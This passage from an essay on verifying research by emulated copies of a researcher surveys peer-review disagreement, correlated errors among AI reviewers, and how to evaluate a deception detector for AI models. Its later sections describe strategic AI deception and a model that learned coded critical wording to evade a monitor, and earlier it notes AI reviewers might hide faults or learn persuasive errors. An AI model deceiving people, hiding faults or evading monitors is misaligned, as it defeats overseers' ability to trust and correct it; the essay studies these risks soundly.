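Before showing reviewers Bob's paper, a project could also ask them how they would collect lies from a language model and what they would count as deception. A reviewer who has just proposed role-play will notice that Bob told the model to lie, while one who reads Bob's method first may accept it. This is a guess about how reviewers would behave, but it would be easy to test, and asking the questions would take perhaps an hour per reviewer.

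### Separate readings

Reviewers should read the paper and write their reports before they talk to each other. Otherwise, the first confident opinion can influence everyone else's, and nobody learns how much the reviewers would have differed.

Reviewers may disagree a great deal about the same work. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees that didn't know about the duplication. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees reached opposite decisions on 203 of 882 papers (23.0 percent). Committees choosing at random with the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35.1 percent. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6 percent. An experiment with 166 papers in 2014 gave very similar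 results, with disagreement on 25.9 percent. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses reviews from another conference, ICLR, to simulate pairs of committees, and its simulation for 2021 closely matches the NeurIPS figure.

Much of this disagreement is about whether a paper is interesting enough, and many papers could have gone either way. Counting near misses as agreement lowers the share of split decisions to 16.0 percent. Only a few cases clearly involved errors. The conference finally rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because it considered them fatally flawed. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

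One committee's approval is therefore fairly weak evidence that a paper is sound. But the disagreement also means that a second committee's review adds information. Copies of Bob would probably disagree much less often, and a reader could easily mistake that consistency for reliability.

Researchers also disagree when they analyse the same data. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions about gambles. Each team had to answer nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to a feature of the task. The teams could start from the raw scans or from scans that had already gone through the first processing steps, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*,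 which reuses the results of 55 of the teams.

No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. On one of the nine questions, 84 percent of teams answered yes, and on three others about 94 percent answered no. On the remaining five, between 21 and 37 percent answered yes. Two teams picked at random would disagree almost half the time on the question where 37 percent answered yes. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority on a question. Researchers who bet on the results beforehand expected far more positive findings than the teams reported, and so did members of the teams.

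This problem also occurs outside brain imaging. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five people reanalysed the data for each of 100 claims, each taken from a different published study. The paper concludes that researchers shouldn't assume the result of a single analysis would hold under other reasonable analytical choices. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) argue in *One data set, many analysts* that better practice could avoid some of the variation between analysts' results.

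Seventy copies of Bob would probably have given nearly the same answers. For the lie detector, it would therefore help to give several outside teams the recorded activity and ask each whether it shows that the detector responds to deception. If the teams disagree, that would show that Bob's conclusion depends on choices he may not have noticed making, though it wouldn't prove him wrong.

### Whether variety beats ability

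A project that can pay for ten reviewers could choose the ten best or ten who differ from each other. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page argued for variety. They simulated solvers searching for high values on a circle of 2,000 positions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every solver has three step sizes between 1 and 12. A solver with steps of 2, 5 and 11 checks the position two places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with five places and eleven, and repeats this until none of the three steps leads to a higher value.

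Each member of a group starts where the previous one got stuck, and the group stops when nobody can find an improvement. A group of ten solvers picked at random finished about two points higher on average than a group of the ten who did best alone. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem comparing a random group, large enough to contain every type of solver, with an equally large group of the best performers from a much bigger pool. If the pool is big enough, the best performers will all be of the same type, so the whole group gets stuck wherever one of them would. The theorem assumes that at every position except the highest, some type of solver can find an improvement, so the random group, which contains every type, always reaches the highest position.

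In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson identified a gap in the theorem's stated conditions and argued that the repaired theorem is close to trivial. The "best" group consists of clones of one imperfect solver, while the assumptions guarantee that the random group has a member who can get past each obstacle. In her view, the theorem therefore has no bearing on groups of real people. She attributed the simulation result to randomness, which often helps in search problems, rather than to diversity.

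Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that the diversity of a group's steps explains its success in the simulation, and that random selection is just one way to get a diverse group. Grim, Singer and colleagues found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) that the result depends on the problem. When every value is random, a solver that does well on one circle has little advantage on the next, so there isn't much expertise to select for. On smoother circles, where neighbouring values are similar, the group of best performers can win.

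Thompson's criticism is fair against anyone who uses the theorem to argue that a mixed committee will beat a committee of experts. But her complaint about clones is much weaker here, because the emulation plan really would produce a group of clones. If Bob is the best reviewer in the field, ten copies of him are very close to the theorem's "best" group.

Two other assumptions in Hong and Page's model are doubtful for reviewers. The first is that some member of the group can find an improvement whenever one exists, but even a varied group of reviewers may all miss an error. The second is that every member recognises a better solution once one of them finds it, but Bob's copies may read a correct objection and think it mistaken. Variety among the reviewers is therefore of little use unless the project also has a fair way to settle disputes.

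### Settling an objection

Reviewers should put each objection in writing, with the claim it concerns and the evidence that would answer it. As with the copies, a majority vote could override a correct objection. It would be safer to let a single specific objection block the claim until somebody answers it, and to have someone other than the copies judge the answer. That judge shouldn't know who is on which side, because an unknown critic of Bob would be in Inoua's position.

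Some disputes depend on a fact that nobody has established yet. For these, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree settle on a study's method together in advance, write down what each side expects, and publish the result jointly. A neutral colleague often oversees the work.

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found no such limit. To settle the dispute, Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as the go-between. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they found that happiness levels off only among the least happy fifth or so of people, at about $100,000, and keeps rising for everyone else. The questions in the 2010 study were good at telling unhappy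 people apart, but most happy people gave the top answers, so the study had measured unhappiness. Kahneman was a careful researcher, and he had missed this for more than a decade.

The same procedure would suit the dispute over claim 4. Suppose a psychologist objects that the detector may respond to the instruction to lie. The copies expect it to flag about 95 percent of lies that nobody asked for, while the psychologist expects about 5 percent. They can agree on what counts as a lie, write down both predictions and let a third person run the four-group experiment.

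Kahneman observed that adversarial collaborators rarely change their minds. Bob's copies might do better if he is as honest as his admirers believe. They also have an advantage over living researchers, because once a critic has persuaded one copy, the project can give the others the same evidence, and they will all know to look for the problem.

Claim 6, that Bob's definition of deception covers the behaviour that matters, is harder to check. A lawyer who handles fraud cases would probably ask straight away about half-truths and omissions. A collaboration could then partly settle the question by collecting, say, 200 cases in which a model misled someone and counting how many involved a false statement. If only 60 did, Bob's definition would miss the other 70 percent.

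The copies might still reply that the other 140 are less serious. Counting can't settle that, because the two sides now disagree about what matters. In that case, the paper should at least state the definition and the lawyer's objection next to the 95 percent figure, so that readers don't mistake the detector for a test of whether a model misleads people.

### Experts on AI-written research

Experts have begun to judge research by AI systems in some detail, though nobody can yet review the work of an emulated researcher. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six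 days, $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance of computing power. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave up on them too soon. One agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. The author who reviewed that paper called that conclusion "a huge leap". Another reviewer thought that the hand-picked personality traits and a possibly circular measure undermined the other paper.

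These are faults of interpretation and design, much like the fault in claim 4, and rerunning the agents' code wouldn't have revealed them. AI reviewers had raised many of the same points but buried the serious ones among minor complaints, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

The two human reviewers had spent months on the same questions, which made them unusually well qualified but possibly biased towards their own methods. They also knew that an AI had written the papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. The logs showed no serious attempt to deceive the reviewers, although training an AI on reviewers' approval could teach it to write persuasive errors.

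In November 2026, five physicists examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists mathematically. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem that the proof partly answers. A computer had already checked the proof. In an early statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the proof's definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

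Douglas and colleagues found two problems that a proof kernel can't detect. They reported on 25 November that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

The committee accepted the result, and its review led to a better test. Checking whether the copies cite earlier work may also help to find errors, since that work often describes where a method fails, and copies who don't cite it may not have read it.

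### Hours, experts and fatigue

Living reviewers need time to read a paper that copies don't. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* summarises a trial of reviewer training in which reviewers spent a little under two hours on each manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues report that they studied only two papers by agents because experts took days to assess one properly.

Suppose Bob's copies write one paper an hour, day and night, and each paper needs three reviewers.

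| Time per review | Reviewer hours per paper | Full-time reviewers needed | Cost per paper at $150 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 6 | 18 | $900 |
| 16 hours | 48 | 144 | $7,200 |

The table assumes that reviewers read for eight hours a day, seven days a week. The shortage of people is a bigger obstacle than the cost. There may not be 144 people in the world who can judge an interpretive claim about lie detectors, and most of the qualified people have their own research to do.

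Mathematicians already face something like this. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45 percent came with some Lean code. Roughly 400 had none, and three of those have since been withdrawn because of a sign error. Three reviewers spending two hours on each of the 400 would need about 2,400 hours in total, and two hours is very little for a mathematical proof. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that 1,147 pages of the Yang–Mills material were still unreleased in early November. Reading them once, at ten minutes a page, would take about 190 hours. The committee has also offered to look at other people's work on the problem, but says it can't promise to review every submission.

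Reviewers may also become less careful as they read more papers, and good copies could make this worse. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading a paper is a different task, but the same could easily happen. If the copies have already removed nearly all the slips, an outsider might read fifty sound papers in a row and then skim the one with an error in the copies' blind spot. Including a few papers with planted errors would help keep reviewers alert.

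Reviewers can also become too familiar with Bob's work over time. Someone who reads his papers every week for a year will learn his vocabulary and usual methods, and may come to think that telling a model to lie is the normal way to collect examples of lying. A project would have to bring in new reviewers regularly, which requires even more experts.

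## Review by unrelated AI models

An AI model can review a paper for less than a dollar, so AI reviewers, unlike living experts, could keep up with copies that write a paper every hour. But such a review is an outside check only if the model doesn't make the same mistakes as Bob or the software that runs his emulation. Two models with different names and owners may have been trained on the same web pages, or one may have been trained on the other's output.

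### What "unrelated" would mean

AI models belong to the same family if they share a developer, a training lineage or a base model (the general model that a developer trains first and then adapts). Being fully unrelated requires more than coming from different families. Neither model can have started from the other's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because an adapted model keeps most of what the original learned, including its errors. The two also need different developers and different training text, since a false claim that is common on the web can reach any model trained on web text. Their training feedback must differ too, because models rewarded by the same people or the same grading program learn to give the answers that those graders favor. Finally, neither can have trained on the other's outputs.

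Training on different text is probably the hardest condition to meet. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, calls it arguably a foundational building block of language models. The organization that runs the archive cites a finding that at least 64 percent of 47 models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of it. Those models are old now, but a developer who collects public web pages independently will still get many of the same ones.

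Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, is common. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) alleges that six Chinese companies distilled versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, extracting billions of tokens. It names Claude Fable 5 as a source for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3, and lists twelve models from four American companies as sources for DeepSeek. Some details look unreliable, because the DeepSeek list covers the period up to mid-2025 but includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later that year.

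Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations. The ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. If so, distillation happens in both directions, which makes unrelated models even harder to find. A project whose emulation runs on Claude couldn't safely assume that Kimi-K3 is unrelated to Claude.

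### What the reviewer shares with the emulation

If Bob's emulation is an adapted language model, it has both Bob's errors and the base model's. A reviewer with the same base model shares at least the base model's errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) shows the effect on questions about medical images. It gave each model wrong answers from six models, without revealing which model had written them. Models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the analysis allowed for some models being more lenient overall.

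*PROVE* (2026), also on medical images, compares self-checking with checking by another model. A checker's score is how often it rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Self-checking scored 0.726 overall, and checking by another model scored 0.821. Some of that gain probably comes from using a better checker. The outside checker in this comparison was GPT-5.4, which scored 0.801 when checking its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.65 on theirs.

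A brain emulation has no base model, so it shares with an AI reviewer only what the reviewer learned from human writing. That still includes papers by Bob, his students and everyone who copied their methods. If most published studies of lie detectors collect lies by asking for them, the reviewer has often seen the method treated as normal. However, its training data probably also includes psychologists' arguments about whether such lies resemble real ones, which Bob may never have read. The reviewer may therefore be able to identify what is wrong with Bob's data but not mention it unless somebody asks the right question.

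### How often models make the same mistake

Some errors seem to come from shared text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers about writing systems from four families of models. The families wrongly attributed features to the same systems, and their patterns of error had an average correlation of 0.91. The study traces this to web text, because the four families had little else in common.

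*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events. This is weaker evidence of a shared fault, because forecasters can make the same error without reasoning badly. If three sensible forecasters all give an event a 20 percent chance and it happens, all three have the same large error.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* has data on over 350 models. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for random choices.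 The random baseline is a bit low because almost everyone finds some wrong options plausible, but a project still gains little from a second reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the first.

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the analysis accounted for company and architecture. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which would count as unrelated if reviewers were chosen by company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

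Shared errors also affect how models judge each other's work. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this preference remained after the researchers controlled for those models' actual accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71 percent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67 percent of those from the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B.

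This can happen without favouritism. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own beliefs, so a wrong answer looks right to it if it would have made the same mistake. For the same reason, a reviewer that thinks the normal way to get a lie is to ask for one would approve Bob's data.

The judges in that study date from 2024, and the multiple-choice data also come from older models, but tests on newer models give little reason to think the problem has gone away. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared how four models rated texts against written criteria. The models were Jev, which returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the ratings where Jev was most confident and disagreed with the human raters, the other three gave the same rating as Jev 96 percent of the time, whereas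 independent errors would have matched about half the time. More expensive models from the same vendors made the same errors. But the human ratings are an imperfect standard, and the raters may have followed conventions that nobody had written down for the models.

### How many judges ten judges are worth

A simple formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. Let eᵢ be 1 if judge i gets an item wrong and 0 if not. Suppose every eᵢ has the same variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n such errors is nσ² from the judges individually, plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

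(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

An average over k independent judges has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this to judges that decide which of two answers is better. Their main panel had ten judges, built from five small open models from 2024 with two prompts each. On 1,133 pairs of answers with a known verdict, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten judges counted as 10/2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges. Adding more judges of this kind helps less and less, because k approaches 1/ρ as n grows, and no number of them would count as more than about 4.8.

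The result was worse for newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they count as 1.4 independent judges, and an unlimited number like them would count as 1.8. The average correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But this mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models from different companies. Adding more independent judges may not improve the verdict if they are often wrong.

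The effective number describes how precise an average is, and it can be badly misleading about errors that every reviewer misses. In the earlier example of Bob's copies, the correlation between two copies' misses is 0.31, so by the formula an unlimited number of copies would count as 3.2 independent ones. But three independent reviewers with the same miss rate would together let through only 0.3 percent of errors, while unlimited copies would let through 5 percent.

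### Errors that every model misses

If every model in a group gives a wrong answer, choosing among their answers can't produce a right one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) uses β for the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A vote, or a program that picks the best model for each question, can therefore be right at most 1 − β of the time. For reviewers, the equivalent of β is the share of errors that none of them reports.

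Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine β when there are three or more models. The table shows this with three imaginary reviewers who each miss half of all errors. A quarter of all errors get past both reviewers in any pair, just as they would if the reviewers were independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero.

| How the misses are arranged | Missed by each reviewer | Missed by any given pair | Missed by all three |
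| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Of every four errors, all three catch one, and each of the others gets past a different pair | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| All three miss errors independently | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Of every four errors, all three miss one, and each of the others gets past a different reviewer | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Comparing the reviewers only two at a time does not show whether the whole group would catch every problem or miss a quarter of them.

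Chen measured β for groups drawn from 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 percent, and its underestimate grew with the size of the group. In a smaller test, all 18 models failed on 5 of 63 programming problems, or 7.9 percent. Both rates are imprecise because they are based on few failures.

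When graduate-level science questions came with a list of options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without the options, all the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7 percent. Reviewing a paper is more like answering without options, since nobody gives the reviewer a list of possible faults that includes the real one.

Chen's data are from June 2026, and newer models would probably solve some of these problems. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, and a rate measured for one group of models is weak evidence of the rate for another. A project would therefore have to measure β for the reviewers it uses.

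### Where a second model helps

Outside models are still of some use as reviewers, despite the evidence on shared errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeats every time, which are much like blind spots. They asked each question 15 more times and kept the errors that never changed. Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many fixed errors, or slightly more. Only 9.6 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's fixed errors were also fixed errors for Llama3.1-70B. Detectors were better at spotting these errors when they read a second model's internal activity as well as the first's.

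This is consistent with the 60 percent agreement on Helm, because that figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. If a second model is wrong on 16 percent of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, it repeats 9.6 percent of the first model's errors. The models Tan and colleagues tested are from 2024, and more capable models seem to share more errors, so the overlap may be larger today.

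Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared two reviews by one model with one review each by two models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 64 of the 150 errors, or 42.7 percent. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85, or 56.7 percent. If the two models had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96.

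However, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Claude reviews together, and two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. So the improvement may come partly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. The automatic scoring was also rough, and the main comparison used some of the better runs.

The clearest evidence for using different models comes from *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of eleven review systems, GPT-5.5, caught 71. Running each general-purpose model three times didn't find additional errors, but different models together caught 91, and adding two commercial review tools raised the total to 93. These models are from the first half of 2026.

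### Running the review

A project has to choose reviewers that are both competent and independent of Bob, and competence varies widely. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in recent astrophysics and machine learning papers. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 percent of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 percent. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's figure to 37.3 percent. Two small models that their developers had trained specifically on peer reviews found less than 3 percent, so models like these may be useless as reviewers even if they are independent of Bob.

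A project can estimate how different two models are without an answer key. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models the same open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' responses became when compressed together rather than separately. A larger saving means the responses share more patterns of wording and structure. After a correction for character frequency, the most different pairs of models had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers, in unrelated tests, as the most similar pairs. The association is modest, so the measure can help a project shortlist reviewers but can't replace testing them on real errors.

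As with human reviewers, the project should collect the reviews separately and hide Bob's name. Each model should work in a fresh session and see only the paper, code and data, not the copies' discussions. Song mentions an earlier pilot in which models that could see previous conclusions simply confirmed them.

The models should give specific objections, as people would, and propose a test for each. People have grounds for trusting Bob's motives that they lack for these models', but they can check a specific objection without trusting the model that raised it. An approval still requires trust, because the model might have noticed a fault and not reported it.

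Before relying on the reviewers, the project needs to test them on papers with known errors and on papers that experts consider sound. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes one way to do this for a program that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. People checked every issue the program raised in 60 papers to see how many were real, and separately planted 90 mistakes in 15 copies of papers to see how many it caught.

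The errors in Bob's own past work are better test material, but a reviewer model may have seen the published criticism in training and be recalling it. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided a similar problem by using papers published after every model's knowledge cutoff. A test for Bob would need recent or unpublished errors, and there may not be many. Even if a group of reviewers catches all of 60 test errors, it could still miss around 5 percent of similar errors.

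### The detector paper's code and its explanation

AI reviewers are well suited to checking claim 2, that the code does what the text says, because they can run the code. In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, a Claude model with detailed instructions found 79 percent of the numerical errors planted in astrophysics papers, and 91 percent when it could also run programs.

For the lie detector, each reviewer could take over the outside programmer's job of testing the code against the paper's text. It could also compare the training and test data, and would find the forty answers that appear in both. Anyone can confirm such an objection in seconds. The copies should still read the code, because in Song's experiment the model that had written the programs was slightly better than the outside models at reviewing them, though clearly worse at reviewing the tutorials.

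Claim 4, that the detector responds to deception itself, is harder. As with human reviewers, it should help to ask the models first how they would collect lies and what else might distinguish those lies from honest answers. Some would probably mention the instruction to lie. They seem less likely to notice it if the project just gives them the paper and asks for errors. In Litvak's experiment, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, no system flagged that one paper was missing its statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Bob's paper has a similar fault, because it leaves out lies that nobody asked for and says nothing that contradicts the data it does include. So the project also needs to ask the models explicitly to list missing comparisons.

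Once a reviewer raises the problem, the four-group experiment can test it, and it doesn't matter how many other models agreed. If five reviewers raise nothing, their silence only weakly supports claim 4. At the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured for leading models, five reviewers are equivalent to about one and a half independent reviewers.

### Prices and false alarms

The reviews cost little. Gemini 3 Flash, the cheapest model Litvak used, cost less than half a cent per paper. The table shows four of the better-known systems.

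| System | Price per paper | Comments per paper | Planted errors caught, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | $0.30 | 51 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | $0.40 | 23 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.03 | 20 | 42 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial tool | about $50 | 31 | 57 |

Checking which comments are right costs far more than generating them. One review from each of the first three systems costs 73 cents in total and produces about 94 comments. If a person needs five minutes to check each comment, the work takes nearly eight hours and costs about $1,180 at the $150 an hour assumed earlier. For copies that write a paper every hour, this would occupy 24 people full time, compared with the 18 needed to give every paper three two-hour human reviews.

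Nobody has a reliable figure for how many of those comments would be false alarms. Litvak didn't measure it. In Song's experiment, roughly two thirds or more of the outside models' comments matched no planted error, though some of these may have identified real faults. Zubeldia and colleagues put the false alarm rate below 10 percent for most systems, but they excluded vague or uncertain claims of error. Objections to mathematics were the main source of the false alarms they counted.

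Some false alarms are easy to dismiss. About 9 percent of the unmatched comments in Song's experiment seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in most of those, the reviewer said that a real tool or feature did not exist. A program could look up such tools and features, merge duplicate comments, and run any test that a reviewer proposed for the code.

Bob's copies could then answer the remaining objections, since their time is less scarce than a person's. When they accept an objection, they can fix the paper themselves. As with objections from people, they shouldn't dismiss the others themselves. If they accept two thirds of the 94, a person has to judge about 31, which takes roughly two and a half hours. The project should also keep objections that only one model raises, since the gain from pooling in Litvak's experiment came from errors that the best model had missed.

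## Judgements that none of the four checks can settle

Even after outsiders have rerun the detector's code, carried out the four-group experiment, vetted the theorem's assumptions, and gathered objections from people and from unrelated AI models, the copies and the fraud lawyer may still disagree about whether half-truths matter enough to count as deception. Somebody also has to make judgements that aren't in the paper, about whether a lie detector was worth building, whether lies staged in a laboratory can stand in for lies that would do real harm, and how much the paper adds to everything else the copies have found out about the next model.

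Evidence is relevant to all of these judgements, but no experiment or proof gives an answer that both sides would have to accept. Without outside influence, Bob's copies would nearly always give the same answers as Bob.

### Three ways of evaluating research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In the kind that is easiest to evaluate, researchers try to improve a number, such as how accurately a language model predicts internet text. Much of the work of making AI more capable is like this, and so is some alignment research, such as trying to reduce how often a model flatters its users.

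In normal science, people ask looser questions, such as whether an explanation fits the rest of the data and what experiment to try next. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly strong record here, because they keep correcting their ideas through experiments and are good at checking mathematics. Economists, who often can't run controlled experiments, have a harder time. He counts most experimental work on today's AI models as normal science. It has an advantage over biology, since researchers can inspect and alter any part of a model and run tests at computer speed.

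That leaves conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, without seeing the answer afterwards. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements are widespread and hard to resolve. In alignment, he includes threat models, overall strategies and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). Formal definitions belong here too because, as Carlsmith points out in a footnote, formal methods can't show whether a formalisation captures the intuitive idea behind it.

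The sorting depends on what tests are available, not on how much abstract thought the work took. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. Research can also change category. As AI has become more capable, researchers can better test ideas about deceptive models that they used to discuss mostly in theory. In the detector paper, claim 1 is about a number, claim 4 is normal science, and claim 6, the definition of deception, is at least partly conceptual.

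Carlsmith hopes to automate the experimental work first and use it to find out which ways of evaluating conceptual work can be trusted. Experimenters could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can reach those results with the AI's help. They could plant subtle flaws in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them. They could also simulate a small civilisation, ask for forecasts of its future, and check them by running the simulation forward.

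Such experiments would be worth doing, and copies of Bob could run thousands of them. But they measure how well a method works on questions that somebody can already answer. We would have to generalise from those results to claim that the method works as well on the definition of deception, and the best available evidence for that claim would come from trying the method on harder and harder cases. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI as good at alignment research as the top human experts without major conceptual advances that can't be tested. Even then, he expects the safety case for that AI to be partly conceptual, because somebody has to fit many different pieces of evidence together.

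### What should count as deception

The dispute over claim 6 has a close parallel in real research. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that nobody yet has the labelled examples needed to test a deception detector properly. They focus on strategic deception, where an AI systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome.

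Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by the shape of its body. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play, perhaps because it has learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. Smith and colleagues want a detector for behaviour like the poker player's, and they warn that behaviour like the dog's may have little in common with it inside a model.

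If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably following a habit rather than trying to change the owner's mind. Experimenters can run a similar test on a language model by changing what it believes about its listener and seeing whether it still says the false thing. Using an example in this way to find an experiment is probably the most useful way to make progress on a conceptual claim, because the experiment can test part of what is in dispute.

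It can also show that an accepted test is worse than it looked. The four-group experiment requires lies that nobody asked for, and one way to get them was to have the model play a salesperson with a faulty product. Smith and colleagues doubt that role-play counts as strategic deception, since the model may just be following instructions in a fiction. They also found prompts that seemed to change what a model believed. If the salesperson prompt does that, the model's answer will contradict what it said when asked neutrally but won't be a lie. The outsider who designed the control would then have made a mistake similar to Bob's.

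No such test would settle all of the disagreement. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that another team trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. An experiment might show whether the model was planning to fool the monitor or had only picked up a habit. But if it was a habit, people would still have to decide whether a deception detector should flag it. Smith and colleagues leave flattery out of their definition, partly because developers can measure and reduce it by ordinary means, but the fraud lawyer might well want it included.

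### Asking rival schools

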